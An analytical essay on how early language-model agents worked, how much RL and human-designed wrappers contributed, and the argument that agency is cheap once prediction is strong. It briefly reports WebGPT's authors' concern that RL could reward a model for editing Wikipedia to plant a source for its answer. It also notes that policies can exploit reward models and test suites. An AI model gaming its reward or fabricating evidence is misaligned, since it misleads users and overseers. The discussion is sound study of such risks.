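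*Inner Monologue*'s tabletop experiments are harder to classify because the paper identifies their model only as InstructGPT, which could mean the RLHF model from OpenAI's paper or one of the models OpenAI sold. But the researchers worked at Google, so they presumably used a model OpenAI sold, and the index lists no PPO model before text-davinci-003. The kitchen version used PaLM, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it.

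### What human feedback taught

Even text-davinci-003 had no RL on tasks like natbot's. Its reward came from human preferences between written responses, not from completing a task such as a purchase. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF is best understood through style, meaning how a model presents information. For example, given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006, a base model continues it like a web page, while a tuned model names George W. Bush and gives his dates in office.

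Style matters for acting because a wrapper depends on it. With a parser as strict as LangChain's first one, a model that follows format instructions has a large advantage over one that doesn't, even if it plans no better.

Scale's tests suggest how this could replace worked examples. Scale had text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002, and about the same as text-davinci-002 had with four. Sorting reviews is much easier than operating tools, and Scale was advertising its own testing software. Still, the result fits the timing of LangChain's general agent, whose prompt had no worked examples.

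### Did instruction tuning explain ReAct?

An appendix to the ReAct paper appears to offer a test, because Yao and colleagues ran the same prompts on PaLM, a base model, and on text-davinci-002.

| Test | PaLM | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 500 questions | 29.4% | 30.8% |
| ALFWorld, 134 games | 70.9% | 78.4% |

They suggested that GPT-3 did better than PaLM "possibly because it is finetuned with human instruction following". That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. The HotpotQA gap is seven questions. The ALFWorld gap is ten games, 105 against 95, with a standard error of about five percentage points if the two sets of results are independent. However, the ALFWorld prompts were the ones that had worked best for PaLM, so GPT-3's advantage may have been larger than the scores show.

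The two models also differed in much more than instruction tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code. ReAct's Wikipedia commands, such as `search[entity]`, look a lot like function calls, so training on code could have helped as much as instruction tuning.

In other comparisons from 2022, models without instruction tuning did better. PaLM planned better than the instruction-tuned FLAN in SayCan, and the larger Codex model beat a large instruction-tuned GPT-3 on Liang and colleagues' robotics programming problems. But PaLM was much larger than FLAN, and Codex was specialised for code. None of these experiments varied only the instruction tuning. They do show that a base model could act from a prompt, because PaLM did so in both SayCan and ReAct.

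### How much RL added to WebGPT

WebGPT is the best contrast from the period because Nakano and colleagues measured the effects of imitation, RL and sampling separately. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the model learned to use the browser by copying human demonstrations, and human comparisons then made its answers more helpful.

The reward model trained on those comparisons gives each answer a score. Nakano and colleagues scaled the scores so that the difference between two answers gives the probability that a person will prefer one of them:

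$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 point means that people should prefer that answer about 73% of the time.

Best-of-$n$ sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. It changes no weights, but it multiplies the cost of each answer. RL instead adjusts the browsing model so that a single attempt tends to score higher. In WebGPT, the quantity that RL tried to raise was roughly

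$$r(\text{question}, \text{answer}) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(a_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{imitation}}$ is the policy that copied the demonstrations. The sum runs over every token the model writes. It grows when the new policy drifts away from the imitation policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the policy could more easily find answers that earn a high score from the reward model but that people don't actually like.

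People preferred the largest RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64 sampling from the imitation model. These preferences correspond to gains of about 0.32 and 0.75 points on the reward scale, so sampling helped more than twice as much. Combining RL and sampling brought little further benefit, which is why the final models used sampling alone.

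Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations. Sampling lets the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. RL makes a policy's behaviour less varied, which hurts exploration, and it needs careful tuning. The imitation model was also a strong baseline, because adjusting its training length and sampling settings had already closed much of RL's initial apparent lead.

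This was also a limited test of RL on acting. After each full episode, the researchers added 15 more in which the model only wrote an answer from references it had already collected, so it browsed in only one episode out of 16. They did this because the answering stage accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores, even though it took far fewer steps. The experiment shows that RL against a reward model that scored answers added little in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence that RL on the browsing itself would have failed.

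Yao and colleagues noted that ReAct's acting-only prompt loosely resembled WebGPT, with a few examples in place of the training. They called ReAct a much cheaper way to get a policy, and it was. But the two systems used different commands and answered different questions, so comparing their scores cannot show how much quality was lost by skipping the training.

### What changed by 2025

RL used to come at the end of the process, but developers have since made it more central. According to OpenAI's system card for deep research, a web-research agent it released in February 2025, RL on browsing tasks taught the model to search, click and scroll. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that April, it said it had used RL to teach both models how and when to use tools. The same month, the Chinese group now called Z AI released GLM-Z1-Rumination, which was trained to search and click through websites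 while reasoning, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

A common version of this training uses the 2022 loop almost unchanged:

1. The model attempts a task several times, calling tools and reading the results.
2. A program checks each outcome, for example by running a software project's tests or comparing an answer with the known one.
3. The training algorithm raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failures. It leaves out the text that came from the tools, since the model did not write it.

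When a program or a known answer determines the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). WebGPT's reward model could only estimate what people would like, and a policy could exploit its mistakes. A policy can also exploit a test suite, but for many tasks a test suite is more reliable than a reward model.

The process has also become more specialised. A 2026 review of training recipes in Interconnects describes developers who train a separate specialist model for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL. Its examples are DeepSeek V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash. The developers then use the specialists to train a general model through on-policy distillation, in which the general model writes its own attempts and is corrected using a specialist's probabilities. The review attributes the method's popularity partly to teams being able to work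 on different domains in parallel.

Developers have already trained today's models on thousands of loops similar to the ones a wrapper runs. A programmer who connects one of these models to a short wrapper does no further training, and the model's weights do not change while it runs, but the result should not be attributed to prompting. A high score today is therefore not evidence of what prediction training alone can do. That evidence has to come from base models, either from existing results with models such as PaLM or from new tests.

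RL on actions also carries a risk that imitation mostly avoids. Nakano and colleagues noted that if WebGPT could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, RL would probably reinforce it if the model stumbled on it and earned a higher reward. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links, but argued that more capable models should face a heavier burden of proof before getting access to the web.

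### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

How much the newer results undermine the 2022 claim depends on what RL does to a model. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, then base models already contained most of what today's agents can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

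They compared base models with versions of the same models that had been through RLVR, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their measure was pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A small invented example with two problems shows why the choice of $k$ matters.

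| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easier problem | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, harder problem | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL model looks nearly three times as good on a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, the base model nearly always solves the easier problem and usually solves the harder one, which the RL model can no longer solve.

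Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover repeatedly. The RL models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs did extend that range.

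WebGPT had shown something similar four years earlier, when the imitation model's best answer out of 64 attempts, as selected by a reward model, beat a single attempt by the RL model. But that reward model made mistakes, whereas pass@$k$ gives credit if any attempt is correct, which is equivalent to perfect selection.

One objection is that a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. The RL model then stayed ahead on AIME even with very many attempts, although they used another language model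 to judge the reasoning, which adds some error. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading a sample of solutions to hard problems by hand. They found valid reasoning in most cases, so guessing probably explains only part of the crossover.

Another objection is that RL may teach new abilities if it runs long enough. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) continued RL for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the resulting model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt, which is hard to describe as bringing out an existing ability. However, the starting model had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so it was not a base model in the sense that PaLM was.

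A controlled study by Charlie Zhang and colleagues (December 2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, helps reconcile these results. They trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each had been trained on before RL. RL produced real gains at pass@128 only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. The claim that RL never adds ability therefore seems too strong, though prediction training still determines much of what RL can build on.

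### Base models in agent loops

Most of this evidence comes from written solutions to self-contained problems. In an agent loop, the model also has to choose actions and respond to results it did not write. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the 2022 systems. It used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to query a search engine while they reasoned, and it rewarded only correct final answers. Its test sets included HotpotQA, which ReAct had also used.

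The researchers applied RL to both base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions began with higher rewards and improved faster, but after enough training the base versions reached a similar level. This gives some support to Yao and colleagues' guess about GPT-3, since their prompted models had no RL on the task to make up for a lack of instruction tuning. It also suggests that a base model already has much of what it needs to learn to search, but it doesn't show that a prompt could elicit all of it. ReAct's own fine-tuning results, from supervised training on successful attempts, are consistent with this.

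The distinction between adding ability and improving reliability also matters less for an agent than for a mathematics test. A base model that could complete a purchase once in a hundred attempts would score well on pass@100, but users would not accept 99 wrong orders for each correct one. Errors also compound within each attempt, as they did for SayCan's robot. If a model picks the right command 90% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a 20-step task in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per command, it succeeds in about 82%. RL that only raised per-command accuracy from 90% to 99% would turn an unreliable demonstration like natbot into something people could use.

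## How much human design work the wrappers contained

Builders can put a great deal of work into the system around a language model without changing the model's weights. If most of these systems' competence came from that work, the short loop makes them look much easier to build than they were.

### What people built, and how often

The design work falls into five kinds: writing worked examples, defining action lists and the parsers that check them, converting the environment into text, providing skills with their affordances, and choosing tasks and prompts. People have to repeat some kinds more often than others.

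The loop only has to be written once, and LangChain's users could connect the same loop to almost any tool. But each new environment needs its own action list, parser and text conversion. natbot's five commands cover most of the web but would be useless for kitchen tasks. This work is easy to overlook when someone else has already done it. For example, ReAct needed no converter for ALFWorld because the game's makers had built it as text.

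Skills take more design work because each one covers a single kind of action in a single environment. The amount of work exemplars take varies. natbot had three for the whole web, while ReAct used two for each type of chore in ALFWorld.

The finished program doesn't show the human work of choosing tasks and prompts. Yao and colleagues tried six prompts on ALFWorld, and the best scored 14 points above the average. Wu and colleagues pointed out that SayCan's tasks were also favourable, because the system received every available object and possible interaction at the start, and the tasks stayed within that set.

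Suppose people spend $L$ hours on the loop, $E$ hours on an environment and $t$ hours on each kind of task. The average for $n$ kinds of task is

$$\frac{L + E}{n} + t$$

With invented figures of 5, 40 and 1, that comes to 8.5 hours per kind of task for six kinds and about 1.5 hours for a hundred. The first term shrinks as more kinds of task are added, but $t$ stays the same. A system that needs new examples or skills for every kind of task therefore still takes a lot of human work to extend, even if its loop is short.

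| Case | Work for each environment | Work for each new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome planner | English templates for 42 actions, 204 demonstrated tasks | None, if a demonstration is similar enough |
| SayCan | Object and location lists, navigation, 17 worked examples | Demonstrations and training for any new skill (68,000 demonstrations in all) |
| Inner Monologue and Code as Policies | Success reports and scene descriptions, or functions for seeing and moving | Worked examples, and in Inner Monologue any new skills |
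| MRKL | Connections to the modules | Question templates and router training for each module |
| natbot | Page conversion, five commands, three worked examples | None |
| ReAct | A few commands | One to six worked solutions in each prompt |
| LangChain | Connections to the tools | Usually just a description of any new tool |

natbot and LangChain needed the least work per task, but they are also the two cases without published success rates. The reliability of MRKL's trained router gives some idea of what the missing work might have bought.

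### Varying ReAct's worked examples

Kambhampati's planning group tested how much ReAct's exemplars contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, May 2024) reported the first results. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added more models, an acting-only baseline and tests on WebShop.

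In a later study, researchers kept ReAct's set-up for ALFWorld but rewrote the worked examples. Google had retired PaLM by then, so they used newer models. Two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. To limit the cost, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60, ten for each of the six types of chore.

Some of the variations changed the thoughts:

- "Thoughts first" gathers all of an example's thoughts into a single plan at the start, with the specific locations removed.
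- "Placebo" replaces each thought with advice such as taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- "Failed actions" adds two commands that the game rejects, along with its reply that nothing happens.

Other variations changed how closely the examples matched the game. In "synonyms", the researchers renamed 36 objects and places in the examples, changing "cabinet" to "cupboard", for instance, while the game kept the old names. They also swapped in examples of other chores. The table gives success rates in per cent.

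| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct's originals | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts (acting only) | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| One example of every chore | 32 | Too long | 23.3 | 50 |
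| One matching, one from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving of thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. Their strongest evidence comes from GPT-4. Its win rate was 70% without thoughts, about the same as PaLM's with ReAct's best prompt, and fell by 43 percentage points when thoughts were added. Both GPT-3.5 models did better when the thoughts came first.

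Claude 3 Opus fits the conclusion less well. It did better with ReAct's examples than with any other version of the thoughts, and placebo thoughts cut its score by nearly half. Chance can explain some of the smaller differences, because with 60 games a 95% interval around a score of 50% extends about 13 points either way, which is wider than the intervals in the paper. But the placebo drop was 27 points, so the content of the thoughts probably affected this model's score. Putting all the thoughts first also works only because ALFWorld doesn't change by itself during a game. A plan made at the start would be less useful on a website or in a busy kitchen.

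The evidence on similarity is much more consistent. When both examples came from a different chore, every model in the table scored below 7%, and an older version of GPT-4 scored zero. Bhambri and colleagues think the models were doing approximate retrieval, which means copying the pattern of a similar solution without reasoning about the new task.

Unfamiliar commands may explain part of the collapse. ReAct's prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so a model learns how to phrase them from the examples. If neither example heats anything, the model has to guess how to phrase that command. But in another experiment, the group showed GPT-3.5 Instruct how to put one object somewhere and asked it to put two there, and success fell from 52% to 9%. Unfamiliar commands can't easily explain that drop, because the new task needed only a repetition of the same steps and no new commands.

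Systems trained on ALFWorld can be brittle too. In results listed by Wu and colleagues, the GPT-2 model that Micheli and Fleuret had fine-tuned on the game succeeded in 95% of games in new rooms when the goals followed the game's templates, but in only 57% when people had phrased the goals in their own words. BUTLER's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Prompted systems are therefore not alone in depending on familiar patterns, although a prompt with two examples covers far fewer patterns than a training set.

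The row with one example of every chore suggests that people could supply the exemplars with less work, by writing six for the whole environment. For the three models that could fit this longer prompt, it worked nearly as well as two matching examples or slightly better. However, the researchers always put the matching example last, where it had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo most, so somebody still had to know which chore was coming. The approach also requires a short list of chores known in advance.

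### Prompts that fit one model

The same experiments showed that adapting a wrapper to each new model takes work that the formula above leaves out. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the game could not parse the output. A more tolerant parser might have fixed this, but the researchers held GPT-4o to the same format as the other models. Claude 3 Opus benefited from extra instructions on how to write an action.

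A sensible change to the examples could help one model and hurt another. When the researchers supplied the shortest possible solutions, which went straight to the right object, GPT-4's success rate doubled to 53.3%. The other three models in the table did worse than before, perhaps because these examples no longer showed how to search.

This makes some of the low scores difficult to interpret. On WebShop, PaLM had succeeded 40% of the time with ReAct, while none of the newer models exceeded 8% with any version of the prompt. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that this is because their randomly chosen shopping instructions had less in common with the example in the prompt. But Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 instructions, so that explanation seems incomplete. Formatting problems may also have contributed, as they did with GPT-4o. The scores show that ReAct's prompts transferred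 badly between models, but they don't establish that the models could not do the tasks.

### Voyager writes its own skills

In May 2023, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, handed much of the work for each task to GPT-4. Their system plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools from them. It writes programs, as Code as Policies does, but also chooses its own tasks, checks the results and builds a lasting library:

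1. **Curriculum.** GPT-4 receives the general aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, a description of the character's surroundings and possessions, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes a next task that should not be too hard.
2. **Code writing.** GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. Its prompt includes control functions written by people and the five most relevant programs from the library.
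3. **Feedback.** The wrapper runs the program and returns any errors and messages from the game, and GPT-4 revises the code.
4. **Self-checking.** A separate call to GPT-4 compares the character's new state with the task and judges whether the program succeeded. If it failed, this call also suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system asks for a different task.
5. **Storage.** The wrapper saves each successful program with an embedding of its description, so that later tasks can find and reuse it.

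For example, GPT-4 might write a program to make a stone shovel. The first attempt fails, and the game reports that making a stick requires two more planks. GPT-4 adds code that checks for planks and makes them if needed. Once the shovel appears in the inventory, the program passes the self-check and enters the library. GPT-4's weights never change, so everything the system has learned is in its stored programs and its record of past tasks.

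Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agent designs that Wang and colleagues compared it with. It took an average of 6 rounds to make wooden tools, while AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones, took 92. ReAct made none in three runs. These margins are approximate because Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other designs to Minecraft, and ReAct received less feedback than Voyager.

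The researchers also removed or replaced parts of their own system. Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of items found by 93%, mainly because some tasks came up before the character could do them. Removing the self-check reduced it by 73%. The system found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages.

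A hand-designed curriculum is a better test of how GPT-4 compared with human design work than a random one, which is a weak baseline. GPT-4's curriculum outperformed both. It also saved people the work of writing one by hand, which took considerable knowledge of Minecraft. The hand-designed curriculum was a fixed list, so it couldn't respond to the character's situation.

The library mattered less in a test with four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in a new world. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs. Without the library it succeeded in 11, but it needed roughly 30 rounds per task instead of about 19. AutoGPT failed in every run, then succeeded in four after the researchers gave it Voyager's library. The stored programs helped, but GPT-4 could usually write new ones when it didn't have them.

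People still supplied a good deal:

- The general aim, and instructions to propose suitable tasks and write reusable code. The curriculum prompt also steers the system towards collecting resources from wood to diamond, according to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a later version of the agent.
- The control functions, built on Mineflayer, an existing library for operating a Minecraft character from a program.
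- The text describing the character's state, and many of the messages that explain why an action failed.
- The division into curriculum, code writing, checking and storage, and the limit of four rounds.

None of the ablations removed the control functions or the description of the character's state, so they show how much the parts run by GPT-4 contributed, but not how far GPT-4 would have got without the human-made interface. The building tasks give a hint. GPT-4's API accepted only text at the time, so the system could not see what it had built. It produced a house and a portal only after people gave it visual criticism or broke the job into steps.

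GPT-4 also made mistakes in the roles it took over. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and it could miss a success when checking its own work, such as when it didn't recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Voyager removed almost all the human work for each new task, but most of the work for each environment remained.

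### Coding with a hundred-line wrapper

If a system fails after someone removes part of its wrapper, the model may have been too weak to manage without help. The failure shows that the system's competence came from the design work only if it persists with a better model. ReAct's use of examples that matched the task met this standard for models up to 2024, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did little better without those examples than GPT-3.5 did.

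Later coding agents suggest the opposite. The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether an agent can fix real problems in GitHub software projects by changing the code. In spring 2024, Princeton University's *SWE-agent* resolved 12.29% of the full set, the best result at the time. Its developers attributed this result to commands and feedback formats they had designed specifically for language models.

The same team later asked whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. The agent in *mini-swe-agent* is about a hundred lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect the model and the computer. It has no special tools. The model writes ordinary Bash commands, and the wrapper runs them and adds the output to the prompt. The benchmark's website calls this a simple ReAct loop. The agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, according to SWE-bench, and later 74% with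 Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The rise from 12% to 74% overstates the improvement, because the first score is from the full set of 2,294 problems and the second is from Verified, a set of 500 that people had filtered. The problems and their solutions are also public, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Still, a wrapper without the special commands now does far better than the 2024 wrapper did. The simpler agent, *mini-swe-agent*, works well enough that SWE-bench uses it to compare language models on equal terms. Its own developers claim that a more recent version beats the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE.

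So the competence didn't depend on the special commands, because performance recovered without them. The systems still relied on human design work, though. Bash is itself an interface that people designed, with decades of tools and documentation behind it, much as natbot relied on websites that people had already built. Developers also now train models on coding tasks in similar loops, so some of the knowledge that Princeton's researchers put into a wrapper in 2024 is probably now in the models' weights.

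### One model in two wrappers

ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison, because its organisers ran the same model in two wrappers. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

The Standard wrapper is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's model in September 2026:

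| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard wrapper at maximum reasoning, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The best run in the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

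OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official wrapper discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the wrapper also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its account.

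The two settings contain no information about the puzzles, no worked solutions and no special commands. They improve the model's memory, which natbot also lacked, and a company can build them once for all its environments. They are still specific to the model, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries. The Standard wrapper took away something these models had learned to use. The gap therefore depends on how well the wrapper fits the model, and doesn't simply measure how much competence people put into the Provider Adapter.

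A better model also recovered much of the performance lost with the Standard wrapper, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still scored well below what it did with the Provider Adapter, so stronger models have reduced the need for a good memory system but not removed it.

Other teams have reported conflicting results on ARC-AGI-3 about how much machinery is worth adding. Strands Agents, an open-source wrapper project, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The project has a product to promote, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. By contrast, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry, based on a smaller open model, that did best with all of its extra machinery switched off.

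### Tools that the model designs

Models can also design parts of the wrapper. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third wrapper, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer. Astra made a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for solutions and plan moves.

In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for predicting how patrols would move. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game, so that Astra could find errors in its model of the rules. In 2022, people did most of this work by hand.

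In the Standard wrapper, Astra invented a compact notation for its plain-text notes, in which a short line could record the positions of the controls or a sequence of planned moves. Nobody had to design a text format for each game, the way Huang, Xia and colleagues had designed one for the scenes in *Inner Monologue*.

ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with human scores, because the human players had no code interpreter. It also doesn't report how much each tool contributed. The games suit such tools because their rules are fixed and a program can represent the whole board exactly. People still supplied the sandbox and the connection to the game.

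## The argument that agency is cheap once prediction is strong

The 2022 systems gave new weight to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human text records a great many agents pursuing goals, in recipes, repair guides, novels and program code.
2. A strong text predictor that receives a goal and a history will therefore predict what a competent agent would do next.
3. A loop can carry out the predicted action and add the result to the history.
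4. The loop costs little to write and run.

If all this is true, anyone with a strong predictor can have an agent for very little extra.

"Cheap" here refers to the extra time and money needed to build an agent once someone has the predictor. It excludes pretraining, which can cost millions of dollars. This is partly reasonable, since the same pretraining also makes translation, summaries and chat possible. But the extra work depends on how well the agent has to perform. Friedman spent a couple of days on natbot, which was unreliable. An agent that people could trust with their shopping would have taken much longer, and it is unclear which kind of agent the argument is about.

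The claims about the loop are safe to accept, because several programmers wrote one in a few dozen to a few hundred lines. The steps about what text records and what a predictor does with it are doubtful.

### From tool AI to GPT-3

Karnofsky had already suggested that turning a tool into an agent would be easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises his reply as two main points, that a tool AI would not be simple to build and that it was not obvious that advanced AI should or would develop that way.

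Yudkowsky argued that a program that recommends good plans for any problem needs a model of the world, a way to search through possible plans and some representation of what the user wants. An agent needs all of these too, so most of the difficulty lies in the parts they share. If that is right, anyone who builds the planning tool is already close to building an agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without asking, such as the program that adjusts a car's fuel mix. He still thought that both planning tools and agents would be hard to build safely, for many of the same reasons.

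Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* added two reasons to let a system act on its own. One is speed. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. The other is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. Gwern expected such agents to come from reinforcement learning, describing it as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

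The 2022 systems became agents, as Gwern had forecast, but by a different method, since nobody rewarded their language models for completing the tasks. Gwern acknowledges this in a later aside in the essay. The idea that a tool might start planning like an agent had seemed "mostly theoretical" to Gwern until GPT-3 imitated agents so well through prediction alone. Gwern also calls imitation learning a form of reinforcement learning. This makes the original forecast look better than it was, because a definition of reinforcement learning that includes copying text rules out very little.

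Prediction also made goals easier to specify. An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is hard to design. A commenter on the forum post wrote that getting a LangChain-style agent to do what its user intends seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as stating the intention in plain English.

### Inferring the author

Two months after ReAct appeared, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposed a mechanism by which predicting text could produce behaviour that serves a goal. People's beliefs and desires shape their intentions, which in turn shape what they write. A language model receives only the text, but the beginning of a document contains clues about its author, and a model that picks up those clues will predict the rest more accurately.

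Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

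The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but 31% of the articles the network generated were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author. The other 36% were consistent only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. The network had no consistent beliefs of its own, but when Andreas started it in the average state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

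Larger models show parts of the same pattern. Andreas describes an experiment on models trained on text adventures and laboratory instructions. Researchers could read facts about objects from the models' internal states with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied those facts. After they changed a model's representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

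Goals are harder to test, but prompts can shift them. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had considered them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts included information about the test questions.

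On this account, a wrapper's prompt works by describing an agent for the model to imitate. ReAct's worked examples, for instance, look like the notes of someone who plans and checks progress, so the model is likely to continue with more planning and checking.

Andreas's claims, however, are too weak to establish that agency is easy to add once prediction is strong. He wrote that models "sometimes" infer approximate and partial beliefs and goals, and that they lacked a way to form long-term memories, solve planning problems or reason about continuous perception and control. He presented text prediction as a starting point that could make later training through interaction more efficient. Several of his most striking examples also came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned on instructions, so they are weaker evidence about prediction alone than the encyclopedia example.

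### What text records, and whose behaviour

Text records some parts of how agents pursue goals better than others. A repair guide gives the steps that work but usually omits the time spent looking for a screwdriver. A recipe includes cracking an egg but not how the fingers move. The 2022 robots fit this pattern, since language models could generate the steps of a chore but people had to demonstrate the movements tens of thousands of times.

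Records of skilled people also leave out situations that skilled people avoid. Gwern gives the example of programs trained only on human games of Go, which could have serious trouble with certain crude strategies because no human in the data had played anything so bad. A household agent that has dropped an egg on the floor may be in a similar position if its training text mostly describes people making breakfast without accidents.

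Even where the records are good, a predictor reproduces the likely action, which may not be the best one. A user can prompt the model to answer as an expert, as in the Professor Smith prompt, but can't easily prompt it to answer as someone better than anyone in the data. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, began by learning to predict human moves. According to Gwern's essay, that brought it to professional level, and playing against itself then took it beyond any human.

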